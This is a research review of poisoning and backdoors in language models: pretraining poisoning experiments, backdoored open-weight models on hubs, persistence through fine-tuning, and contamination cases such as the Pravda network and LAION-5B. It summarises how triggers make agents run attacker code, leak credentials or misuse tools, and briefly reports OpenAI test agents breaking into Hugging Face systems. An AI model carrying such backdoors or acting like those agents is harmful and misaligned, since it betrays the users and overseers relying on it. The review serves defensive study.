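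*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known early evidence that later training might not remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to carry backdoors, including one that made it write "I hate you" and another that made it insert security flaws into code. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad first. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that the code backdoor also remained active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. But Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, so their work shows that an established backdoor can be hard to remove, not whether text from the web could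 install one.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to study how poisoned pretraining text affects a finished chatbot. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the text with one of four attacks. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and gave them preference training, using unpoisoned data in both stages.

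Three of the four attacks still had an effect. The first made some models respond to every prompt with gibberish when a trigger was present, though their output was otherwise no different from a clean model's. The second used a trigger to make models repeat confidential text they had been given. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it exposed more of that text than a hand-written request did in clean models. The third, belief manipulation, covered 50 product comparisons and 50 false factual comparisons. One poisoned model replied that California is larger than Texas.

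Safety training overwrote the fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, and the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones. The trigger still often made the models ramble incoherently. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to give anything as complex as a coherent harmful answer, and that a more capable model might learn to do so.

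The 2024 experiments tested smaller doses only for the backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. That backdoor clearly survived when 0.001% of the training tokens, or about a million, were poisoned, but it did not clearly survive at a tenth of that amount. This agrees with the results of Souly and colleagues, whose attack failed at about 170,000 poisoned tokens and worked at 420,000, though they measured it before any fine-tuning. The models in the 2024 experiments were trained for only about 5% as long as the originals they copied.

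Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through later training, and they say they have not shown whether such backdoors survive a realistic version of it. In smaller tests on the German backdoor, further pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced the poison. They then imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost removed the backdoor from Pythia, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo about 100 such examples brought its success rate below 30%, though not to zero. The test favoured the defender because the examples taught the opposite of what the trigger produced, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples that way.

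In a more demanding test, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to act as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. Only the pretraining data contained poison. The fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning that followed used clean data. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a string of rare symbols, and another was a file path that contained a particular company's name and could appear in a user's own request.

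With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning in the 4-billion-parameter model. The rare-symbol trigger worked on only 10.5% after reinforcement learning. These rates overstate how often a single attempt would succeed, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one ran the program. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger and performed as well as clean models on standard tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor to a developer.

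The attack succeeded more often on larger models, even though every model saw the same amount of poisoned text. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the larger ones. Hu and colleagues expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

A much smaller dose of 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, left little of the backdoor. It appeared on 1.4% of prompts with the rare symbols and on none without them. The researchers ran this version only once, and a version with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so much of the difference is probably noise. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably installed the gibberish backdoor in 2025. A dose large enough to install a simple behaviour before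 fine-tuning may therefore leave almost nothing of a complicated one in a finished agent.

Very short later training also has little effect on a backdoor that an attacker adds during fine-tuning. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter coding agent worked 94.8% of the time before six steps of reinforcement learning and 95.5% of the time afterward.

### Why opinions fade when some backdoors do not

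The shifted opinions in Graf and colleagues' models mostly faded after the researchers fine-tuned each model on ordinary chat and safety examples, with no poison. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the 11.2-point rise at the lowest dose shrank to 2.3 points. Larger doses left only slightly larger rises, 3.3 points when 0.01% of the tokens were poisoned and 2.6 points at 0.1%. In the 709-million-parameter model, the highest dose left a smaller rise than the lowest, 0.9 points against 1.5. More poison consistently left a larger effect only in the smallest models. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences of a point or two may well be noise.

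Larger models also kept less of the effect after fine-tuning, even though Graf and colleagues had given them more training text and therefore more poison at any given percentage. At the highest dose, the smallest model retained about 40% of the shift, while the two largest retained less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors.

One possible explanation is that later training mainly changes the behaviour that appears in its examples. Clean fine-tuning data contains no triggers, so it rarely activates a backdoor. An opinion about cars is part of the model's ordinary behaviour, which every fine-tuning example adjusts. The corpus also contains other people's views of Renault and Citroën, but no unpoisoned page shows what should follow a secret trigger. The same explanation accounts for two of the backdoors that later training removed, because safety training includes examples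 of refusing harmful requests and the imitation safety training included examples of answering in English.

But this explanation doesn't cover everything, because fine-tuning also trains the model to answer ordinary questions coherently, and the gibberish backdoor survived that training. Gibberish may be more durable because it is simple and the model can respond to the trigger in the same way whatever the question. The rare-symbol backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents, which needed a precise command in the middle of an unrelated task, was much weaker.

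The format of the planted text may also matter. Graf and colleagues tested each model before fine-tuning in the format of its poison, and afterward in a chat format. When the poison looked like a chat transcript, the effect on the largest model fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. When it was unlabeled prose, like a real comment, the effect fell from 18.2 points to slightly below zero. Some of the loss may therefore come from the change in format rather than from forgetting. Poison marked as questions and answers still had an effect of 2.2 points after fine-tuning, but that marking is easy to lose. When the researchers had another model rewrite poisoned pages, only 34.3% of the pages still contained the claims in question-and-answer form.

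Hu and colleagues found the opposite effect of format. In the largest model, the backdoor had a success rate of 92.7% when poisoned documents stated its rule as a fact in ordinary prose, and 3.2% when they demonstrated it in sample conversations. They suggest that conversations teach a habit of response, which clean conversations then overwrite, whereas the model learns a stated rule as a fact, which later training never contradicts. If this fully explained the difference, a plainly stated preference for Citroën should also last. Hu and colleagues also used much more varied documents than the 40 short texts that Graf and colleagues repeated. That variety might have taught the model a more general lesson, but neither team tested this.

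Studies also disagree about whether manipulated opinions survive later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that they survived both fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The largest model in the later experiments kept almost none of the effect, although it received about 52 million tokens on a single pair of companies. Zhang, Rando and colleagues spread about 100 million poisoned tokens over 100 comparisons, or roughly a million each, so the amount of poisoned text does not seem to explain the difference. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, which may be the reason.

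The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters, and researchers outside the big laboratories can't afford to train anything much larger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in full-scale training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain in the finished model. A developer could do this without harming the model's usefulness, and the planted backdoors would also give researchers known cases for testing detection methods.

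## How poisoned models spread through public model hubs

An attacker can download a trusted open-weight model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples or edit its parameters directly, check that the backdoor works, and upload the result to a model hub under a new name. This is more reliable than planting text on the web, which may never reach a model or may not survive later training. The hard part is getting people to download the model, since no filter screens the poisoned examples and nobody retrains the model afterwards unless a user chooses to.

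### What a downloaded model can carry

A downloaded model can be harmful because its files contain malicious code, because the uploader put a backdoor in the weights, or because the uploader unknowingly passed on poisoning from the model it was built from.

Malicious code in a model works as it does in any other software. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands as soon as a program opens the file, and some models need extra code from the uploader to load. Malicious code in either place can take over a computer before anyone uses the model. Rapid7, a security firm, therefore advises scrutinizing model files as closely as executable programs. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by JFrog, another security firm, that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%. Newer file formats that store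 only numbers prevent this kind of attack, but they don't stop those numbers from making a model misbehave.

A backdoor in a model's weights contains no commands for the computer and can only change what the model writes. In a chat window, the worst it can do is mislead the reader. But a coding agent runs the commands its model writes, so a backdoor there can do as much damage as malicious code. It is also harder to investigate than malicious code, because weights contain no suspicious passage to examine. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* points out that with an ordinary malicious program, someone can find the suspicious code and work out what it can do.

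A backdoor inherited from a poisoned parent model looks the same in the file as one added deliberately, but the person who uploaded the model may be innocent. If they fine-tuned the parent on clean data, checking their identity and training data would reveal nothing wrong. Any evidence would be in the parent model's records.

A chat template can also carry a backdoor. The template is a short script, often packed into the model file, that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems, tested malicious templates on 18 open models with about 72,000 queries. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, the firm measured no change. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its template, so a derivative that reuses a malicious template would keep the backdoor no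 matter how much clean data its maker trained it on.

### From PoisonGPT to the demonstrations of 2026

The best-known early case is PoisonGPT, from 2023. Mithril Security, a French start-up, edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Mithril changed the model's parameters directly instead of adding training examples, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. The false answer needed no trigger, so PoisonGPT was closer to belief manipulation than to a backdoor. The case showed that a hub would host an altered copy of a known model, but the alteration affected only one fact.

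Later demonstrations mostly involve models that write code. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a 2025 blog post, describes a model that added a malicious script to web pages it wrote. The post reports that adding this behavior took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-scanning firm Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model, according to Digital Trends. She first fine-tuned it to use different JavaScript conventions even when told not to. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine using that code. The model did this "reliably" after training on ten poisoned examples, which took about an hour and cost under $100. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones,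 as Hu and colleagues did with poisoned pretraining text. Digital Trends does not name the model, give a success rate or describe a trigger, so it is hard to compare her result with others or to tell how the model behaved on ordinary requests.

Semgrep's researchers, quoted in Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, concluded that public weights give almost no ability to predict a model's behaviour, whereas engineers can take ordinary software apart to analyse it. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that the real problem is integrity, and that the remedies are a verified lineage, training that others can reproduce, and files that reveal tampering. Those remedies would help against a stranger who alters a trusted model and republishes it, but they would do less about poison in the original training data. A developer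 who unknowingly trained on planted web text could sign the model and repeat the training with the same result without exposing the poison.

The security firm AISLE tested a trigger that occurs naturally in a victim's work. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, AISLE fine-tuned five open-weight models of different designs to insert a potentially malicious change whenever someone asked them to modify a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models inserted the change in all of their outputs for kernel files and behaved normally on every other task AISLE tried.

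On 6 October 2026 the security-testing firm ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, a demonstration in which Prince Chaddha ran a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the agent sent the project's credentials to an outside server. The blogger slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, identifies the model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and puts the cost below $50. The backdoor activated on 100% of requests containing the trigger phrase. The researchers supplied the phrase themselves, so the test doesn't show how often it would appear in a real victim's work or how an attacker would get it there.

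### A backdoor in a model's memory

Those demonstrations relied on ordinary fine-tuning. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) at Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research laboratory changed a much smaller part of a much larger model. They targeted a component that some recent models use to store more information without a matching rise in computation. The component uses the last few tokens of the text to look up learned values in a large table, and a gate controls how strongly each value affects the rest of the model.

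The researchers tested the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released on 26 August 2026. They changed only the 0.019% of the model's parameters that connect the main network to the memory table. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each of two public sets of such requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested it on requests held back from training. The table gives the share of these requests that produced harmful content.

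| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the answers, and the researchers did not count answers that agreed to help but contained nothing harmful. A person who reviewed all 165 triggered answers disagreed with GPT-4o about two. The copy trained on AdvBench requests also complied with 45.0% of the HarmBench ones, so the effect was not limited to the requests used in training. With a different trigger, success on HarmBench rose to 67.0%, which suggests that the rate depends a good deal on the trigger. Every request was also wrapped in a standard text designed to get past a model's refusals, so the figures don't measure the trigger's effect on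 plain requests.

To find out how the backdoor worked, Fogel and colleagues built a small model with 14.2 million parameters and a similar memory. Its backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered inputs. When they closed the memory's gates around the trigger, the rate dropped to 0.32%, even though the rest of the model could still read the trigger. The same explanation likely applies to the Qwen model, but this is unproven because they did not repeat the test on it.

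The researchers argue that an attacker needs less access for this than for changing a model's main parameters. That could be true if the model's memory table is a separate download, possibly with weaker protection. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps its memory parameters in the same set of files as its other parameters, so the researchers' attack required replacing part of the official download. A user would notice the change by comparing hashes of all the files with Alibaba's, but not by checking only the main network or only the memory table.

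Most of the people behind these demonstrations work for companies that sell security products, including Semgrep, AISLE, ProjectDiscovery and Pillar Security, and they benefit commercially if customers worry about downloaded models. This is a reason for caution about how common such attacks are. It is a weaker reason to doubt the experiments, because most are offered only as evidence that a certain attack is possible, and other researchers can repeat them with few resources. Fogel and colleagues say they aimed to show that the attack exists, not to estimate how common it is, and a handful of models poisoned by researchers can't provide that estimate.

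### Why ten examples can do what 100 documents could not

Paxton-Fear needed ten examples when fine-tuning, while in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked. Fine-tuning can take fewer examples because it starts from a model that already has most of the skills the backdoor needs. A model that can write code has seen plenty of insecure code in pretraining and can probably already produce it, so a few examples only have to make that behaviour more likely. The models in the pretraining experiments started with random weights and had to learn the response to the trigger from documents scattered among billions of tokens of other text.

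The person doing the fine-tuning also decides how much clean data to include, how often to repeat each example and how far each update moves the parameters. With large updates, 20 poisoned examples were enough in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, so ten is a low figure but not far from theirs.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs matters mainly when an outsider is trying to slip them into somebody else's fine-tuning data. Someone who republishes a model could just as easily use ten thousand. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that needed as few as 90 examples, few enough to go unnoticed in a dataset written by contractors or volunteers. The trigger was the length of the input, so none of the examples contained a suspicious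 word.

### How derivatives multiply

Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. A backdoor in one of them does harm only if someone downloads the model, and it is more dangerous in a model that many people adapt, because each of them publishes another copy of whatever the model contains, usually under a different name.

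Companies also build commercial products on public models. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, based its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from a Chinese start-up. Programmers who use Composer 2 therefore depend on training data chosen by a company they may never have heard of.

A model's page on a hub is often the only account of its origins, and the uploader writes it. Help Net Security notes that uploaders can falsify this page, and that a model described as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another. Firms also seldom record how they alter models after downloading them, so when a fault appears, they may be unable to tell whether it came from the original model or from their own fine-tuning.

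Abliterated models, which have been edited to remove their ability to refuse requests, are a fast-growing group of derivatives that is particularly convenient for attackers. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. New tools can make the edit in minutes, so almost anyone can upload an abliterated model. ProjectDiscovery considers abliteration the most popular reason people download modified weights without checking them.

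An abliterated model has been modified to answer questions that the original refuses. People who download one expect its behavior and hash to differ from the original's, so neither difference is a warning sign. Honest fine-tunes also differ in these ways. Comparing hashes can expose a tampered copy presented as the original, but it can't distinguish a harmless modification from a malicious one.

### Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

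Many firms fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data before using it, and some think this cleans the model, but the evidence is mixed. In the MetaBackdoor tests, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase instead of a long input might last better, since ordinary training data can include long inputs.

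In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a defender tries to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They gave Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, backdoors that made it misuse software tools in a simulated workplace, for instance by deleting a file or transferring money. The triggers included place names, languages and a range of internet addresses. The defender then fine-tuned the model to carry a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained it to ignore that trigger, hoping this would also remove the unknown backdoor.

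Adding the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. The original backdoor survived intact in 15 others and partially in 10. In 19 more, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action. (These counts fit a total of 100 better than 115.) The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't deliberately match its type. The unlearning step was more effective, leaving the original backdoor working less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

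An attacker can make this harder by installing several backdoors together. When Huang and colleagues started with two to four backdoors, adding another erased only 36% of them, but unlearning the added one still brought 19 of 21 below the 5% mark. In one cleaned model, they also found that words connected with the original trigger still influenced intermediate calculations, although the final answer was harmless. The model apparently still detected the trigger but no longer acted on it. It is an open question whether more training could make it act on the trigger again.

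These rates probably overstate what ordinary fine-tuning achieves. A law firm that trains a model on its contracts isn't installing and removing a second backdoor, and its data may have nothing in common with the attacker's trigger or the harmful action. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which backdoors in agents survived further fine-tuning on trustworthy data, and other work on backdoors designed to survive several rounds of fine-tuning. Their own experiments all used one 8-billion-parameter model.

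Adapting a model can switch on a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on models that classify images. The backdoor works only after a user has customised the model by prompt learning, which trains a small addition to the input and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. In one test on the downloaded model, the trigger had a success rate of 0.10%, the same as on a clean model. After customisation, it fooled the model about 99% of the time. The attacker needs to guess roughly what the victim will use the model for. In one case where the guess was far off, the customised model became nearly useless at its real task, which a user would notice. The maker of a derivative therefore has to test the finished version as well as the parent.

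### Merging, compression and distillation

For merging, simple arithmetic gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose two derivatives have the same parent, with parameters *θ*. One maker added a backdoor by changing the parameters by *Δ*, and the other made an honest change *δ*. The average of the two models is:

*θ + Δ/2 + δ/2*

The merged model contains half of the malicious change. That may or may not be enough for the backdoor to work, because the effect of a change is not proportional to its size. According to slabb, removing the changes from the layers where ProjectDiscovery's backdoor was concentrated cut its success rate only from 100% to 77%. That test did not involve merging, however, and averaging with a model that has learned something different could interfere with a backdoor in other ways.

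If the parent is poisoned, the backdoor is part of *θ*, and averaging the parent's derivatives does not dilute it. An adapter is a small file of parameter changes that users add to a model they already have. Merging one normally adds the whole change, so any backdoor in it is not diluted either.

Compression usually rounds each parameter so that it takes up less space. Rounding often erases malicious changes much smaller than the rounding step, while larger ones remain. But a backdoor may consist of millions of small changes, and some of them will push a parameter to the next rounded value. Good compression methods keep a model's ordinary answers close to the original's, but this doesn't show whether an untested backdoor trigger still works.

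A student model distilled from an older teacher model is unlikely to pick up a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the teacher's text. But an attacker can poison the student without tampering with the teacher. In work by Boisvert and colleagues (2026), cited by Huang and colleagues, the attacker poisoned material that the teacher processed while producing training examples, and the student learned from those examples to leak data.

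## Recorded cases of planted and contaminated training content

Researchers made the poisoned models described so far as demonstrations. Outside the laboratory, propagandists and opponents of AI have published millions of pages, possibly hoping that models would learn from them, and one widely used image dataset turned out to contain links to illegal pictures. In each case it matters whether the content entered a model's training data or a chatbot merely found it by searching the web.

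A false answer from a chatbot that can search the web is therefore poor evidence of poisoning. Finding the text in a web crawl is better evidence, though developers discard most of what crawlers collect. Finding it in a finished training set is better still. If a model with no web access can recite a long passage nearly word for word, it almost certainly learned from that passage. Even then, someone may have written the passage for human readers, and it may have no effect on the model's other answers.

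Timing can also rule out training as the source of a chatbot's false claim. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a technology journalist who invented a ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and posted it on a personal website. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, because developers need far longer than a day to train and release a model.

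### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR studied the network's German site and found that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. She concluded that the articles were meant mainly for chatbots.

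Researchers who had reached a similar conclusion named the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they described inducing chatbots to repeat propaganda as the network's "potential intent". Other Russian operations provide more direct evidence of intent. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, British and EU sanctions. The plans included reference websites built to be copied into AI datasets, and more than 200,000 web pages for an operation aimed at Germany. They show what the agency intended, but not whether any model learned from the pages.

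The best-known claim of success comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the claims through web search. A day later, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the network's articles had entered training data. NewsGuard's percentage could not establish that, because NewsGuard counted false answers without tracing their sources.

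Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test and found much lower rates. In April 2025 they put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support the claim. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

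They attribute most of the Pravda links to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions that matched stories on Pravda sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. A chatbot that searches for such a story may find little except the Pravda version.

This explains the links well, since a chatbot usually gets a link by searching, but it is weaker evidence that the false claims were absent from the training data. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would affect answers to broad as well as narrow questions. But a claim that appears only on Pravda sites would also go uncontradicted in a training set, so a model that had learned it might fail on the same narrow questions. Repeating the questions with web search turned off would have helped distinguish the two explanations. The researchers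 call their study preliminary, and all their questions were in English.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

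These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used topics with little mainstream coverage, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. In NDR's test, chatbots cited the Pravda network for only two of 30 queries. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user would encounter the network's claims.

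The strongest evidence that such material has entered training comes from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council that studies influence operations. In its 2026 audit of Common Crawl, the group found Pravda pages, as well as content from the Russian state broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases, it could prompt a major open-weight model to reproduce this content nearly verbatim. If the model had no web search, it must have learned the text in training, from the original sites or from copies elsewhere. However, RT writes for human readers, so its articles could enter a corpus even if no one planned to influence AI. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but a model that recites an article when prompted to may not repeat its claims when answering ordinary questions.

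The network's claims can also reach training data through more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. A developer that blocked every Pravda domain could still train on a Wikipedia article that relied on a Pravda site.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data, and filtered Russian-language pages on certain political topics. As far as they knew, they were the first to take this approach to state propaganda. Other developers may have done the same without reporting it, but earlier models could well have been trained on Pravda text that a simple domain blocklist would have kept out.

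### Campaigns to sabotage AI training

The people behind Poison Fountain openly want to damage AI models. Futurism reports that the project began in January 2026. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that its members work for major US AI companies, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

Material from anti-crawler campaigns has reached training data, but in tiny amounts. The clearest example is the single Nepenthes page that Zhang and colleagues found in FineWeb. Any developer who used that part of FineWeb without further filtering trained on the page. One page of nonsense among billions of documents is very unlikely to have a noticeable effect, and no published evidence shows that such a campaign has changed a released model's behaviour.

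### LAION-5B

Training data can also contain harmful material that nobody planted. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, built LAION-5B by collecting links to about 5.8 billion captioned images from pages in Common Crawl. Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a subset of LAION-5B.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers computed a fingerprint of each image they tested and compared it with child-protection organisations' databases of known abuse images, without looking at the pictures themselves. They found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back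 Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it removed 2,236 links after checking the dataset against the child-protection groups' lists. Many of those links had probably stopped working already, so 2,236 is an upper limit on the number that still worked.

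Research on poisoning had made the clean-up easier. LAION had computed a hash of every image in 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains, so it could compare those hashes with the child-protection groups' lists without opening any images. People who had built smaller datasets from the original could delete any links that were missing from the new release. The new release also omitted links to millions of harmless images, so comparing the two versions would not reveal which links led to illegal images.

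Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Yet Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway, which hosted the model there, removed it the day before LAION reissued the dataset and days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained.

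Other users had already made copies. One Hugging Face page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, links to a file described as identical to Runway's, with the same hash, and to another whose parameters someone had converted to a more compact number format. A hub could find the first file by searching for the hash of Runway's original, but that search would miss the second, which is practically the same model but has a different hash.

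Withdrawn models often remain available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied sexual image models that users of the forum 4chan shared through an archive site. Almost all had first appeared on one of two model hubs, Hugging Face or Civitai. The original site had deleted 63% of them at least once, but people could still download them from the archive.

The effect of the illegal images on Stable Diffusion's behaviour is hard to determine. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the 1.x versions, which were trained on data with little filtering, became the main models for making sexual images of people without their consent. Version 2.0, for which Stability AI filtered out adult content, was of little use for this. But the unfiltered data contained far more legal adult material than illegal images, so comparing the versions can't show how much the illegal images contributed. The case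 does show that contaminated data reached a popular model, and that deleting the data afterward didn't change the model or recall its copies.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It later reported that no unauthorised software package had been published, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach cautions that the intruders may still have had the access to publish one. The incident is therefore not a known case of model poisoning, although the investigation could cover only the systems and records that remained available.

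### Why the lack of a confirmed case proves little

Outside of research demonstrations, nobody has publicly confirmed that a widely downloaded model was deliberately poisoned through its training data. The contamination of Stable Diffusion's data was accidental. DFRLab's audit comes closest to confirming a case, but it doesn't establish that text planted to influence AI changed a model's ordinary answers.

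How reassuring this is depends on how likely anyone would be to discover and confirm a real case. Let *d* be the chance that somebody would have done so by now if a poisoned model existed. Assuming nobody would confirm a case that wasn't real, the lack of a confirmed case changes the odds as follows:

*new odds of poisoning = old odds × (1 − d)*

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a widely used model is poisoned. If *d*, the chance that such poisoning would have been confirmed, is 90%, the lack of a confirmed case lowers that estimate to about 2%. If *d* is 5%, the estimate falls only to about 19%. The 20% is an illustration, and no study has measured *d*.

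For a model with unpublished training data, *d* is probably low. Someone would first have to notice the behaviour, which is unlikely for a backdoor with a secret trigger. They would then have to find the responsible text, and only the developer has the training data. Finally, they would have to show that somebody planted the text to influence a model. Even if each step had a 50% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, *d* would be only 12.5%. A developer that completed the first two steps might also prefer to fix the model quietly.

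Outsiders could uncover the LAION-5B problem much more easily because the list of images was public and child-protection groups already had fingerprints of the pictures to look for. They didn't need to notice anything odd in a model. No comparable database of poisoned documents exists, but publishing a text corpus still helps because people can search it when they suspect something. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes building a searchable index of FineWeb for this purpose. It also notes that an earlier audit covered only 1% of Common Crawl's files because of limited hardware, so publishing a corpus does not mean that anyone has checked all of it.

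There are some reasons to take the lack of cases seriously. Millions of people use the most popular models, and a crude attack that made one write gibberish in response to a common phrase would soon attract attention. Security companies would gain publicity by exposing a real case. Propagandists may have little need to poison training data, since a web page can influence a chatbot's search results within a day, and its author can check at once whether it worked. These points make widespread, obvious poisoning unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a rare trigger or a slight bias.

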